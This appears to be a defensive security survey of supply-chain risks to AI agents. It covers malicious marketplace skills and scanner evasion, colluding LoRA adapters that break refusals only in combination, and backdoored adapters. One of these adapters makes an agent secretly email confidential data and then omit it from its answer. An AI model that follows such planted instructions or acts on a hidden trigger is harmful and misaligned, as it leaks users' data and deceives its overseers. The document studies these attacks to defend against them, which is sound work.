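A phone's operating system gives each app its own permissions, but most agents do not do this for skills. When an agent loads a skill, the instructions enter the model's context alongside the user's request, and the scripts run as the agent's own programs, so the skill gets whatever access the agent has. If the clinic downloads a skill to tidy up referral letters, and its agent can also open patient records, the skill can make the agent open them. An agent can have far more access than a task needs. Sidik and Rokach found that OpenClaw,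 a popular open-source agent that people run on their own machines, offered at least 15 tools in every session, while a summarising task used only one.

### From ClawHavoc to skills.sh

OpenClaw's users get skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. In early February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal reported in *From Automation to Infection* that it had detected hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills within a few days. One account had published over 300, disguised as tools for services such as Yahoo Finance, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. Koi Security counted 341 malicious skills and called the campaign ClawHavoc. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the skills told the agent to fetch and run a program, supposedly as part of the installation. The program stole browser passwords,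 cryptocurrency wallets and access keys for other computers.

OpenClaw then arranged for VirusTotal to scan every skill on ClawHub. The marketplace now approves skills that appear harmless, labels suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans all active skills daily.

In June, the security firm AIR demonstrated an attack that daily rescans would not catch. It published a skill that contained nothing malicious but sent agents to an outside web page, which AIR could rewrite after the scan. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that every scanner AIR tried marked the skill safe. The eventual payload was harmless by design and collected only the user's email address. AIR promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement and, by its own count, reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious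 AI Skill*, describes what appears to be the same demonstration and cautions that the company behind it sells security products.

Real attackers have also waited before making a skill malicious. In August, the security company Zenity reported a campaign on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. The attackers cloned existing skills under similar names, waited for the copies to gain downloads, and then added instructions to steal credentials. Zenity put total installs for one family of these skills at more than 1.7 million, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. That figure counts installs, not users, and Zenity could not say how many people the campaign harmed.

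Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity had identified, but people who had already installed them had to delete their own copies. Bouzoukas (2026) had argued in March, in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, that marketplaces should notify affected users and be able to stop a bad extension from running. Deleting a skill may not be enough, because some malicious skills write to the agent's permanent memory, and those entries can influence the agent after the skill is gone.

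In October, VirusTotal published a larger analysis, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), which covers 35,878 skills submitted to the service. VirusTotal classed 6,637 of them as malicious. About 62% of the malicious skills contained only plain-language instructions and no malicious code, so a scanner that looks for harmful programs would find nothing in them. Most did not conceal the instructions, so a careful reader could have noticed them, although the wording might make them look routine. Only 90 hid them from reviewers, a count that VirusTotal considers a lower bound.

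Some of these instructions cause harm through the skill's normal function. One skill for sending marketing emails included an instruction to copy every message to an outside address. Another, for looking up World Health Organization statistics, included an instruction to report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero regardless of the data.

### Scanners and disguised skills

Most skill scanners read a skill's files before installation and report whether it looks malicious. Some search the files for suspicious patterns, some use a language model to assess them, and others do both. Ji, Xu and colleagues tested eight scanners on 1,613 malicious skills from an archive of ClawHub, though they ran the two slowest on a sample of only 100.

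The researchers applied two kinds of automatic disguise, each intended to change a skill's appearance without changing its effects. They assumed that the attacker could read the scanners' rules, which is realistic because the scanners are open source. Of the skills each scanner had originally flagged, more than 90% passed it after the stronger disguise. For most of the pattern-matching scanners, more than 80% passed after the lighter one.

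A disguise that broke the skill would be of little use to an attacker, so the researchers disguised the skills in a public benchmark of 87 tasks and gave them to two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Neither agent's success rate fell measurably. This test covered only useful work, but in the sandbox tests described below, the harmful instructions in disguised skills usually still took effect.

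Testing a scanner only on undisguised skills can therefore greatly overstate how much it catches. In a separate test on real malicious skills, Cisco's scanner caught 98.6% of them undisguised and 10.1% after the lighter disguise. Ji, Xu and colleagues recommend keeping such scanners as a lightweight first filter and basing trust on what a skill does when it runs.

### Running the skill in a sandbox

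A sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can run without reaching anything valuable. The Hong Kong researchers built SkillDetonate, a sandbox for skills.

1. An agent inside the sandbox loads the skill and tries to carry out its instructions, including any that the skill produces only while running.
2. When the agent or a script opens a sensitive file, the sandbox supplies a marker in place of the real secret.
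3. The sandbox tracks the marker through files, programs and the agent's own text.
4. It flags the skill if marked data goes to an unapproved address, if the skill writes outside permitted folders, or if it installs or runs a program from an untrusted source.

The markers let SkillDetonate distinguish a skill that only opens a sensitive file from one that also sends the contents elsewhere. Without them, the share of harmless skills it flagged rose from 2% to 16%.

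SkillDetonate caught 97% of 150 synthetic malicious skills and 87% of 622 real ones, averaged over each skill's original form and both disguises. The researchers had started with 703 real skills but excluded 81 whose harm they could not reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81, it would have caught about 77% of the 703.

The 2% false-positive rate is three mistakes in 150 harmless samples. The 95% Wilson interval is 0.7% to 5.7%, but the true uncertainty is larger because the samples were apparently 50 skills in three forms each. The samples also came from the synthetic benchmark, and harmless skills on a real marketplace may behave in more varied ways.

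Most of the real skills that SkillDetonate missed got through because the sandboxed agent read the malicious instruction but did not follow it. In other cases, the attack needed a live server or an account that the sandbox did not provide. Missing an ignored instruction matters less if the operator's own agent would also ignore it, but a different model might follow it, so operators should run the sandbox with the agent they use.

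These results are little evidence of how well the sandbox would work against an attacker who adapts to it. The two disguises were designed to fool scanners that read files. So was a third, from other researchers, and SkillDetonate caught 89% of the skills that used it. Ji, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a skill could check for the sandbox and behave well there, and that no test run is guaranteed to expose every hidden behaviour. Their threat model also covers only harm that comes from the skill's own files, which excludes AIR's skill. A sandbox run before AIR rewrote the web page would have found nothing wrong.

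### How many alarms are real

The value of a sandbox to a marketplace depends on the share of its skills that are malicious. Suppose a marketplace tests 10,000 skills, of which 1% are malicious, and the sandbox has an 87% detection rate and a 2% false-positive rate. Of the 100 malicious skills, it catches 87 and misses 13. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 198. The probability that a flagged skill is malicious is then

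87 / (87 + 198) ≈ 0.31.

More than two-thirds of the flagged skills are harmless, even though the sandbox wrongly flags only 2% of harmless skills. If the marketplace blocks every flagged skill, it rejects 198 harmless ones from honest publishers. If it asks people to review all 285 flagged skills, they will mostly see harmless ones and may stop looking carefully, as the users of approval prompts do.

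The 1% is an assumption, and published estimates differ widely. Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026) reports that the security company ESET found over 3,000 malicious skills among nearly 900,000, or about 0.33%. VirusTotal's figures work out to 18.5%. Part of the gap probably comes from selection, since VirusTotal counted skills that people had submitted for scanning. Each company also uses its own definition of malicious. The table applies the same detection rates to each share of malicious skills.

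| Share of skills that are malicious | Malicious skills in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Harmless skills flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33% (ESET) | 33 | 29 | 4 | 199 | 13% |
| 1% (assumed) | 100 | 87 | 13 | 198 | 31% |
| 18.5% (VirusTotal) | 1,850 | 1,610 | 240 | 163 | 91% |

The false-positive rate is also uncertain. At the 1% share, its interval of 0.7% to 5.7% means that between about 70 and 570 harmless skills would be flagged.

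The sandbox still helps someone choosing among the skills that pass. In the 1% example, 9,715 skills pass and 13 of them are malicious, so the risk per skill falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 750. If the clinic picked six skills at random, its chance of getting at least one malicious skill would fall from about 6% to 0.8%. But people do not pick skills at random. AIR advertised its skill, and the attackers on skills.sh copied names that users already knew.

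An attacker can also submit many versions. If each has a 13% chance of passing, an account with 300 malicious skills, like the one on ClawHub, would get about 39 through.

SkillDetonate is also slower than Cisco's scanner, taking about two and a half minutes per skill instead of 21 seconds. It would need almost 18 days to test 10,000 skills in one sandbox, though a marketplace could run many sandboxes at once.

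### What a signature proves

An operator can also decide whose skills to accept. In Metere's scheme, a digital signature lets the runtime check who endorsed a skill and whether anyone has changed it since.

1. The publisher uses a private key to sign the skill's content together with its manifest, the list of capabilities it declares.
2. The operator keeps a list of trusted publishers' public keys and locks it before the agent reads any outside text.
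3. Before loading the skill, the runtime finds the publisher's key on the list and verifies the signature. If the key is missing, or if one character of the skill has changed, the skill does not load.
4. The runtime also checks that this publisher has the authority to sign this class of skill and to vouch for the level of testing it claims.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed exactly this content, not that the content is safe or that the publisher examined it. If the key was stolen, the publisher may not have been involved. The signature also does not cover web pages that the skill tells the agent to read, so AIR could have signed its skill and the demonstration would still have worked.

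Protection against an unknown attacker comes mainly from the operator's list of trusted publishers. The people who cloned skills on skills.sh could have used their own keys to put valid signatures on their copies. A runtime would have loaded those copies unless it accepted only a few known publishers. But that restriction excludes much of what a public marketplace offers. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* says that one marketplace listed over 40,000 skills within months, mostly from unvetted community contributors.

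A trusted publisher may also turn malicious or lose control of a key. The operator can then remove the key from the list, but a skill that the agent has already loaded may keep running. Metere lists this as an open problem.

### Pinning the approved version

Signatures do not stop a publisher from releasing a harmful update. To prevent the runtime from loading one automatically, the operator can pin the version it approved. The operator records the skill's hash at approval, and the runtime recomputes the hash before every use and refuses to load the skill if the two differ. Metere applies the same principle to testing, so any change to a skill cancels its test result. The runtime also rejects an older signed version once it has seen a newer one, so an attacker cannot bring back a version with a known flaw.

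Pinning would have protected users who installed one of the skills.sh clones while it was still harmless, but not those who installed it after the attackers added the malicious instructions, who would have pinned the harmful version.

The hash would not have helped against AIR's skill either, because it covers the skill's files and AIR changed only the page they linked to. An operator could close this gap by requiring each skill to include all its instructions and blocking it from fetching more. But some skills exist to fetch current information, and any page they read can contain new instructions.

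Pinning also makes updates more work. Ji, Xu and colleagues note that checking the hash before each run breaks skills that update themselves. The operator also has to review every new version, including those that fix security problems.

### Enforcing declared permissions

A runtime can limit what a skill does even if its instructions have changed. In Metere's scheme, the manifest might allow the clinic's referral-letter skill to read one folder and contact one server. When the agent requests an action, a gate outside the model determines which capability the action needs and blocks the action if the manifest doesn't include it. An instruction to read the patient database or send data to another server would fail, whether it came from the original skill or from a web page that someone rewrote later.

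This would have limited AIR's method, because a new page could not have given the skill new permissions. It would also have made ClawHavoc harder, because a skill that claimed to look up share prices would have had to declare that it downloaded and ran programs. Someone still has to notice when a skill requests too much access. Bouzoukas describes a hypothetical invoice-reconciling extension that requests broad access to email and files, which looks reasonable for the job.

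The gate can't detect misuse of a permission that the skill needs. A skill for sending emails has to declare that it sends emails, so the gate might let it send a hidden copy to an outside address unless the gate also restricts recipients. Similarly, the malaria skill needs no extra permission to report a false number. The gate also doesn't control scripts that bypass it, so the operator has to restrict those through the operating system. Two skills may also be able to do something together that neither could do alone.

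Metere tested his own company's reference implementation. Ten families of language model wrote 9,724 requests for it, about half of them hostile. An unprotected version blocked no requests. The runtime, which combined the permission checks with an audit and a scanner for leaked data, caught 76.3% of the hostile requests and wrongly flagged almost none of the legitimate ones. With a behavioural monitor added, it caught 80.2% of the hostile requests and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the legitimate ones.

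According to Metere, the runtime caught every request that contained a real fault, and it fell short of 100% because the models often failed to write a working attack. But the requests were written to fit four types of fault the audit is designed to detect, such as an action without an approval. The test therefore shows that the runtime handles those faults well, but not how it would handle a marketplace skill whose author stays within the declared permissions.

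### Hiding what the task does not need

An operator can also limit the tools and skills available in each session. Sidik and Rokach's layer, AgentWarden, classifies the user's first message as one of six types of task, such as summarising or email. It shows the agent only the tools that type of task needs and adds the rest to a block list in the runtime's settings, so the agent can't use them even if it learns they exist. When the type is unclear, as in about 12% of sessions, AgentWarden allows only a few tools for reading and searching.

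For summarising, this cut the tools from 15 to 4 and removed all those that Sidik and Rokach class as dangerous. Across 100 mixed tasks, a policy that AgentWarden had learned from simulated sessions cut the average from 13.0 tools to 4.5. In production testing, however, the learned policy offered the same single tool for every task. When this happens, AgentWarden falls back on hand-written rules, which left an average of 5.8 tools in the 100-task test.

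The same approach could apply to skills. The clinic's agent might see the billing skill only when someone is working on a bill, so a poisoned billing skill would not affect prescriptions. Sidik and Rokach list malicious skills among the threats that AgentWarden addresses, but their hostile tests used dangerous requests and injected text rather than marketplace skills.

A malicious skill would still be available whenever a user asked for the task it claims to perform, and it could then use whatever tools that task requires. The four tools left for summarising include one that reads files and one that fetches web pages, which together may be enough to leak a document. The clinic would therefore need to restrict which web addresses the agent can contact, as well as which tools it can see.

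## Adapters that are safe alone and harmful together

A runtime can hide tools and block web addresses, but neither step controls how two adapters interact inside the model. In *Colluding LoRA*, Ding (2026) built pairs of adapters in which each adapter left a model's refusals intact on its own, but the two together made the model comply with most harmful requests. The requests needed no special wording or secret phrase.

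The attacker in Ding's threat model uploads adapters to a public repository and has a copy of the open base model, but cannot tamper with the repository's scanner or the operator's software. The attack works only if somebody loads both adapters. To make this more likely, the attacker could present them as a matching set or recommend in the documentation that people use them together.

### Why two safe results do not settle the third

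In linear composition, as the first section described, the runtime adds both adapters' changes to the base weights W₀:

W = W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂,

where each ΔW is one adapter's BA. Ordinary vetting tests the model at W₀ + ΔW₁ and again at W₀ + ΔW₂. The weights add up neatly, but the behaviour does not.

Two adapters can be safe alone and harmful together partly because small shifts may not change a model's behaviour until they together cross a threshold. Suppose the model refuses whenever an internal score is above 1, and the base model scores 3 on a harmful request. If each adapter lowers the score by 1.5, the model still refuses with either one alone, at a score of 1.5, but complies with both, at a score of 0.

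The changes also interact across layers. Take two successive layers with weights U and V, and ignore everything between them. With both adapters loaded, the output for an input x is

(V + ΔV₁ + ΔV₂)(U + ΔU₁ + ΔU₂)x.

Multiplying this out gives the terms ΔV₂ΔU₁x and ΔV₁ΔU₂x, in which one adapter acts on the other's output. Neither single-adapter test contains these terms. A real model has dozens of layers with non-linear steps between them, so it has many more such interactions.

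Ding's measurements look more like the threshold case. Each adapter alone made harmful answers somewhat more likely but left refusals about as likely as before. Refusals became unlikely only when both adapters were loaded.

### Results on three models

Ding used three open models to test a mathematics adapter and a style adapter trained on Shakespearean text. The harmful requests came from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Two automatic classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own, labelled each answer as harmful or not. Each cell below gives the percentage of answers labelled harmful by Llama Guard 3, then by the HarmBench classifier.

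| Model | AdvBench, either adapter alone | AdvBench, both | HarmBench, no adapter | HarmBench, either adapter alone | HarmBench, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0 / 0 | 98.2 / 80.4 | 25.0 / 3.1 | 17.6–25.3 / 1.5–4.6 | 90.4 / 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 / 0 | 100 / 91.1 | 31.5 / 11.5 | 19.8–34.6 / 4.0–10.5 | 95.3 / 68.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 0 / 0 | 98.2 / 83.9 | 26.4 / 5.6 | 16.0–21.6 / 0.9–1.6 | 90.4 / 60.5 |

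The judges disagree a good deal on HarmBench, where Llama Guard 3 flagged at least a quarter of the answers from the unmodified models. Both judges flagged a much larger share of answers when the two adapters ran together. The rates are lower on HarmBench than on AdvBench, probably because Ding used other requests from AdvBench to build the adapters.

All the AdvBench percentages are multiples of 1/56, which suggests that the test used only 56 requests. If so, the reported zeros are compatible with a true rate of harmful answers of up to about 5%.

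Tests of usefulness would not have revealed that the pair was harmful. Loading both adapters changed each model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than one point, and the models still refused under 2% of harmless requests. On Llama3-8B, each adapter also improved the model's predictions on the kind of text that adapter was meant for.

Ding tested whether merging in general caused the harm by pairing each adapter with a harmless coding adapter on Llama3-8B. The HarmBench classifier classified 16.0% of answers as harmful with the coding adapter alone, 16.4% with the style adapter added, and 4.3% with the mathematics adapter added instead, compared with 60.5% for the colluding pair. The effect therefore seems specific to the pair, though this control used only one harmless adapter on one model.

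Ding also split the effect across sets of three and four adapters. With a full set loaded, the model gave harmful answers about 65% of the time, compared with an average of 0.6% or less when the adapters were loaded individually. A larger set is harder for an attacker to deploy, because the operator has to load every adapter in it. Testing only pairs might miss the effect, but Ding does not report how two adapters from a set of three behave without the third.

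### What screening the weights detected

Repository operators would prefer to find bad adapters by examining their weights, without running the model. Safe LoRA, a published defence, subtracts a model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards. It treats the difference as a "safety" direction and measures how well an adapter's change lines up with it in each layer. *SafeMERGE* (2025) uses a similar comparison to find the harmful layers of a single fine-tune and blend them with layers from a safe model.

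Ding ran Safe LoRA on the colluding adapters and also on a harmless adapter and an openly harmful one. The harmless adapter scored highest, the openly harmful one scored lowest, and the colluding adapters mostly fell in between, but the gaps were too small to tell them apart. Ding suspects that the safety direction also captures the ability to follow instructions coherently, which the colluding adapters kept.

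PEFTGuard, a classifier trained to recognise adapters with hidden triggers, consistently labelled both colluding adapters for Llama3-8B as harmless. Its training data contained nothing like them, so the result is stronger evidence about the existing classifier than about a retrained one. Both tools also examined the adapters one at a time. Self-report audits and publisher signatures have the same limitation when an operator applies them to each file separately.

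### When nobody intends it

Harmless adapters can weaken safety too. Ding's coding adapter on its own nearly tripled Llama3-8B's rate of harmful answers, from 5.6% to 16.0%. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that purely harmless training examples can compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024), training for reasoning and for medical assistance reduced safety the most, which is a concern for a clinic. Each of these effects comes from a single fine-tune, so testing each adapter alone can detect them.

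Evidence is mixed on how much harm combining adapters adds. In Ding's control pairings, neither colluding adapter noticeably raised the coding adapter's rate of harmful answers. But *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) cites evidence that merging can inadvertently produce a model that answers harmful requests both of its source models would have refused. The paper also presents a deliberate attack, using altered models that are about as safe as unmodified ones until they are merged. Merging raised the rate of harmful answers from a baseline of 1.9% to as much as 85.4%. Because this attack is deliberate, that figure doesn't indicate how much safety is lost when merging causes harm by accident.

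*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found that blending two instruction-tuned models with their own base versions, from before that tuning, unintentionally lowered their safety scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text. The scores levelled off near those of the base models, at about 43% to 60%. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) merged two versions of a small Gemma model, one trained to recognise harmful prompts and the other to refuse them. The merged model kept refusing but largely lost the ability to recognise harm, a loss that a count of refusals can miss. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes plain merges of a safety model and a task model that sometimes leaked technical hints in reply to harmful prompts. Some of these merges also refused harmless requests, including questions about basic medical triage.

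Accidental loss of ability is easier to demonstrate. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) added four harmless public adapters to Llama 3.1 8B, for mathematics, code, general language and medicine. The model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 70.7% to 60.3%, and its score on a programming test from 62.8% to 44.5%. Halving each adapter's change before adding it brought the mathematics score back to 70.5% and the programming score to 56.1%. They did not measure safety, so it is unclear whether halving would also preserve the model's refusals.

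They also found that many public adapters fail basic checks. Of 80 random adapters, only 7.5% matched their declared base model exactly and changed its weights by more than a trivial amount. Mismatches matter because including one adapter made for Llama 3 in a merge on Llama 3.1 roughly doubled the loss in mathematics. Both checks take little compute, and an operator can run them before testing any behaviour.

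### Counting the combinations

A collection of n adapters contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ subsets, if we count the empty set and the single adapters.

| Adapters | Pairs | Sets of three | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 66 | 220 | 4,096 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | about 10^301 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | about 167 billion | about 10^3010 |

A machine that tests one combination per minute would need about an hour for the 66 pairs, less than three days for all 4,096 subsets, and 95 years for the pairs from 10,000 adapters.

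Ding's example of 10,000 adapters overstates the work of checking pairs, because adapters built for different base models aren't used together. Aharon and colleagues mention a study that gathered about 1,000 public adapters for one version of Llama. Checking every pair of those would take one machine just under a year, so a large repository could do it with a few dozen machines. Checking every set of three would take 316 machine-years, and checking larger sets is impractical.

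A repository can still test selectively, and Ding suggests giving priority to high-risk combinations. Because the attacker needs publicity, the repository could start with adapters that one account uploads together or that a description recommends using together. The attacker could respond by uploading them from separate accounts and promoting the pair elsewhere.

### An allowlist of tested combinations

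An operator has an easier problem than a repository because the operator decides which adapters are in the store and which combinations may run. An allowlist for the clinic could work as follows.

1. The manager lists the combinations that the staff need, with a fixed strength for each adapter.
2. Someone tests each combination on harmful requests and on the clinic's ordinary tasks.
3. For every combination that passes, the manager records the hashes of the base model and the adapters, their strengths and the method of combining them.
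4. When a session requests a set of adapters, the runtime builds the same record and refuses to load the set unless the record is on the list.

The method belongs in the record because software can combine the same files in different ways. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, added the thin matrices before multiplying them, which gives

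(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁.

The last two terms do not occur in Ding's linear composition, so a test of one method does not cover the other. Similarly, a test at one set of strengths may not cover another. If each of twelve adapters could be off or at one of three strengths, there would be 4^12, or about 16.8 million, configurations to test. Ding's analysis suggests that small changes in strength would not disable the colluding pair, so the operator can't rely on turning the adapters down slightly.

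This makes the system less flexible. A doctor who wants to combine the plain-language adapter with a new translation adapter has to wait for a test. A thirteenth adapter adds 12 pairs to test, or doubles the number of subsets if the clinic wants to allow all of them. An update to the base model invalidates every entry.

Capability profiles reduce the number of tests. If reception, the doctors and the billing office each use four adapters, each profile has 11 combinations of two or more, so the clinic needs at most 33 tests beyond the single-adapter ones. It could also load only one adapter at a time and pass text from one step to the next. This would stop the adapters from interacting through the weights, although text from one step could still influence the next.

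The tests behind the list should measure the worst result. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) warns that merging a refusal adapter with a capability adapter can weaken refusals. It recommends reporting worst-case results alongside averages and having a person decide whether to deploy. A good average over the clinic's twelve jobs could hide a very poor result in one of them.

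A colluding pair like Ding's is easy to catch once somebody tests the right combination, because the model then often complies with ordinary harmful requests. The lowest compliance rate in the table for both adapters together is 47.8%. Even at that rate, the probability that the model would refuse ten independent requests in a row is 0.522^10, or about 0.15%. An adaptive attacker could also make the harmful behaviour depend on a trigger. Ding cites earlier attacks that divide a hidden behaviour among several components and activate it with particular input, and a short test would probably miss those.

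### A trigger hidden in one adapter

A hidden trigger also works in a single adapter. Liu and colleagues trained a mathematics adapter for Llama-2-7B to mention Amazon when asked about OpenAI, and it did so in 92.5% of its answers. Merging it with a clean coding adapter lowered the rate only to 80%. When the coding adapter had the hidden behaviour, merging it with a clean mathematics adapter reduced the rate from 85% to 55%. The merged models still beat the base model at both mathematics and coding.

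*LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can train a hidden behaviour once and merge it into many useful adapters without further training. A single file in a store may therefore already be a combination of adapters, and the operator cannot count or test its parts.

Merging sometimes helps the defender. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports work in which averaging several models' weights removed hidden triggers that the defender did not know about. Liu and colleagues' results show that an operator can't count on this. When they merged the infected mathematics adapter with one trained against its known trigger, the rate fell only to 75%. Doubling the defensive training data reduced it substantially further.

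Accuracy tests do not reveal triggers of this kind. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, put one into an adapter that makes a small Qwen model detect prompt injection, and the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs held up. The intended trigger was a reference to one RFC, a numbered technical document about the internet, but a reference to any RFC activated the backdoor. A tester may therefore need to guess only the right kind of trigger rather than the exact one.

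An adapter can make an agent take an action when a trigger appears. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) trained such an adapter for a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters, set up as an assistant in a drug company. When a researcher mentioned confidential compound data, the model emailed the data to an address stored in the adapter's weights. It then gave a helpful answer that didn't mention sending the email. The email tool was a dummy, so no data left the machine.

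In September 2026, the software company Red Hat reproduced the demonstration using four test prompts. The base model behaved properly on all four. With the adapter loaded, it sent ordinary email correctly and answered a public question, but on both prompts involving confidential data, it tried to send the data out. The test shows that the attack is possible, but four prompts are too few to estimate how often it would succeed.

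Kaplan thinks defenders should watch what the agent does on the computer where it runs and compare it with what the user asked for. His company, Origin, sells software for that purpose. Red Hat, which also promotes its own products, recommends restricting what the system can reach over the network and loading only approved adapters, pinned by hash, when the server starts. The serving software in the demonstration has an optional setting that lets anyone who can reach its interface load, use and unload an adapter while the model is running. Red Hat would prohibit that setting in production.

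Red Hat claims that the network policy would stop the stolen data from leaving, but its sample rule restricts only incoming connections to the model server. That rule makes it harder for an intruder to load an adapter, but doesn't stop an adapter that is already loaded from sending data out. An operator would need a separate rule for outgoing traffic.

Even an outgoing rule may not be enough for the clinic, because an email to a thief can leave through the same mail server as an email to a patient. As with a malicious email skill, the clinic would also have to restrict the recipients. None of this would help against Ding's pair, because the harm is in the answer itself.

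## Removing a capability instead of forbidding it

When the answer itself is harmful, a developer could serve a model that lacks the knowledge needed to give it. However, much sensitive knowledge is dual-use. Virology helps people make both vaccines and weapons, so some customers need knowledge that others should not have.

The simplest way to keep knowledge out of a model is data filtering, which leaves sensitive texts out of the training data. But each capability profile then needs its own training run, and few developers could afford several runs of their largest model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a way to get all the profiles from one run. The work comes from AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that none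 of its production models uses GRAM and that they might never use it.

### How GRAM confines a domain to a module

Each layer of a standard language model contains a block of neurons, called an MLP, that transforms the activations of each token. GRAM keeps one large core block and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive domain. If h is the input to this part of the layer, the output is

h_out = Σ mᵢEᵢ(h) = m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h),

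where E₁ is the core block, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and each mᵢ is 0 or 1. The core is always on, so m₁ = 1. With four domains, a provider could serve a customer cleared only for virology by setting m to (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The four switches allow 2⁴ = 16 profiles.

Ordinary training would spread knowledge of virology across all the weights, so these switches would achieve little. GRAM therefore controls which weights learn from which text.

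1. The developer labels each batch of training text as general or as belonging to one sensitive domain.
2. On a general batch, training updates the core. In some of these batches it also switches on and updates one module at random, so that the core works well whether modules are on or off.
3. On a virology batch, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time.
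4. When the provider serves the model, it sets m to match the customer's profile.

In step 3, the "core" includes everything the domains share, such as the attention mechanism that relates tokens to one another. In the main experiment, training updated the core on a random half of the sensitive batches. Updating it more often improves the model's general knowledge but also lets more of the sensitive material into weights that nobody can switch off.

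### What a compute ratio measures

Roland and colleagues judge a model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of unfamiliar text. They convert the loss into training time by comparing it with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data. If L(s) is the baseline's loss on a domain after s training steps, then

compute ratio = L⁻¹(tested model's loss) / L⁻¹(baseline's final loss).

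A ratio of 0.6 means that the model predicts the domain's text as well as the baseline did 60% of the way through its training. A ratio of 1 means that it predicts the text as well as the finished baseline.

The first test used models with 26 million parameters and two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics, four of which stood in for sensitive domains. On topics the models were supposed to keep, GRAM averaged 0.95 and separately filtered models averaged 0.96. When the models kept stories about aliens but not stories about deadlines, GRAM predicted the deadline stories slightly worse (0.61) than the filtered model, which had never read one (0.65). Part of the difference may come from a weaker core, since GRAM also scored lower on the general stories in that profile (0.93 against 0.97).

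The score on a forgotten topic stays above zero because the loss counts every word. Most words in a story about a deadline could appear in any story, and the model learns to predict them from the other topics. In sample sentences from the later experiments, removing a domain raised the loss mainly on specialist words such as "fission" and barely changed it elsewhere. The score should therefore be compared with the filtered model's score, which can be high. Stories about bygone eras scored about 0.90 under both methods, even when the models were supposed to lack that topic.

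A ratio well above zero can still reflect a real loss of knowledge. Given a story opening about a strange whirring outside a boy's house, GRAM wrote about an alien with the alien module on and about tiny robots working in the fields with it off.

The ratio also magnifies small differences in loss, because loss falls slowly as training continues. Suppose loss fell in proportion to s^(−0.1). Halfway through training, the baseline's loss would be 2^0.1 ≈ 1.07 times its final value, so a model with a ratio of 0.5 would have a loss only 7% higher than the baseline's final loss.

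In the story models too, isolation lowered scores on kept topics. GRAM scored 0.88 on kept topics and 0.69 on forgotten ones when sensitive batches never updated the core, compared with 1.04 and 0.89 when they always did.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The second experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the niche programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The general data included papers in the same format as the sensitive ones, so the modules had to learn the subjects rather than the layout.

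Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering, LoRA adapters that add single domains to a filtered model, and MaxEnt. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, tries to remove knowledge after training by making the model's predictions on sensitive text as uncertain as possible. To test whether an attacker could recover what each method had removed, they fine-tuned the model for each removed domain on 512 sequences (about half a million tokens) for up to 200 passes and recorded the best result. The table gives compute ratios averaged over five profiles.

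| Method | General text | Domains kept | Domains removed | Removed domains after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA on a filtered model | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Filtering needed five full training runs to produce the five profiles, while GRAM needed one.

MaxEnt appeared to remove the most knowledge before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning then closed 83% of the gap between its score and the baseline's, compared with about a fifth for GRAM and a tenth for filtering. MaxEnt had mostly suppressed the knowledge and left it in the weights, where fine-tuning on half a million tokens could bring it back. Other unlearning methods might do better. GRAM was also somewhat easier to reverse than filtering, perhaps because its core had learned from half of the sensitive batches.

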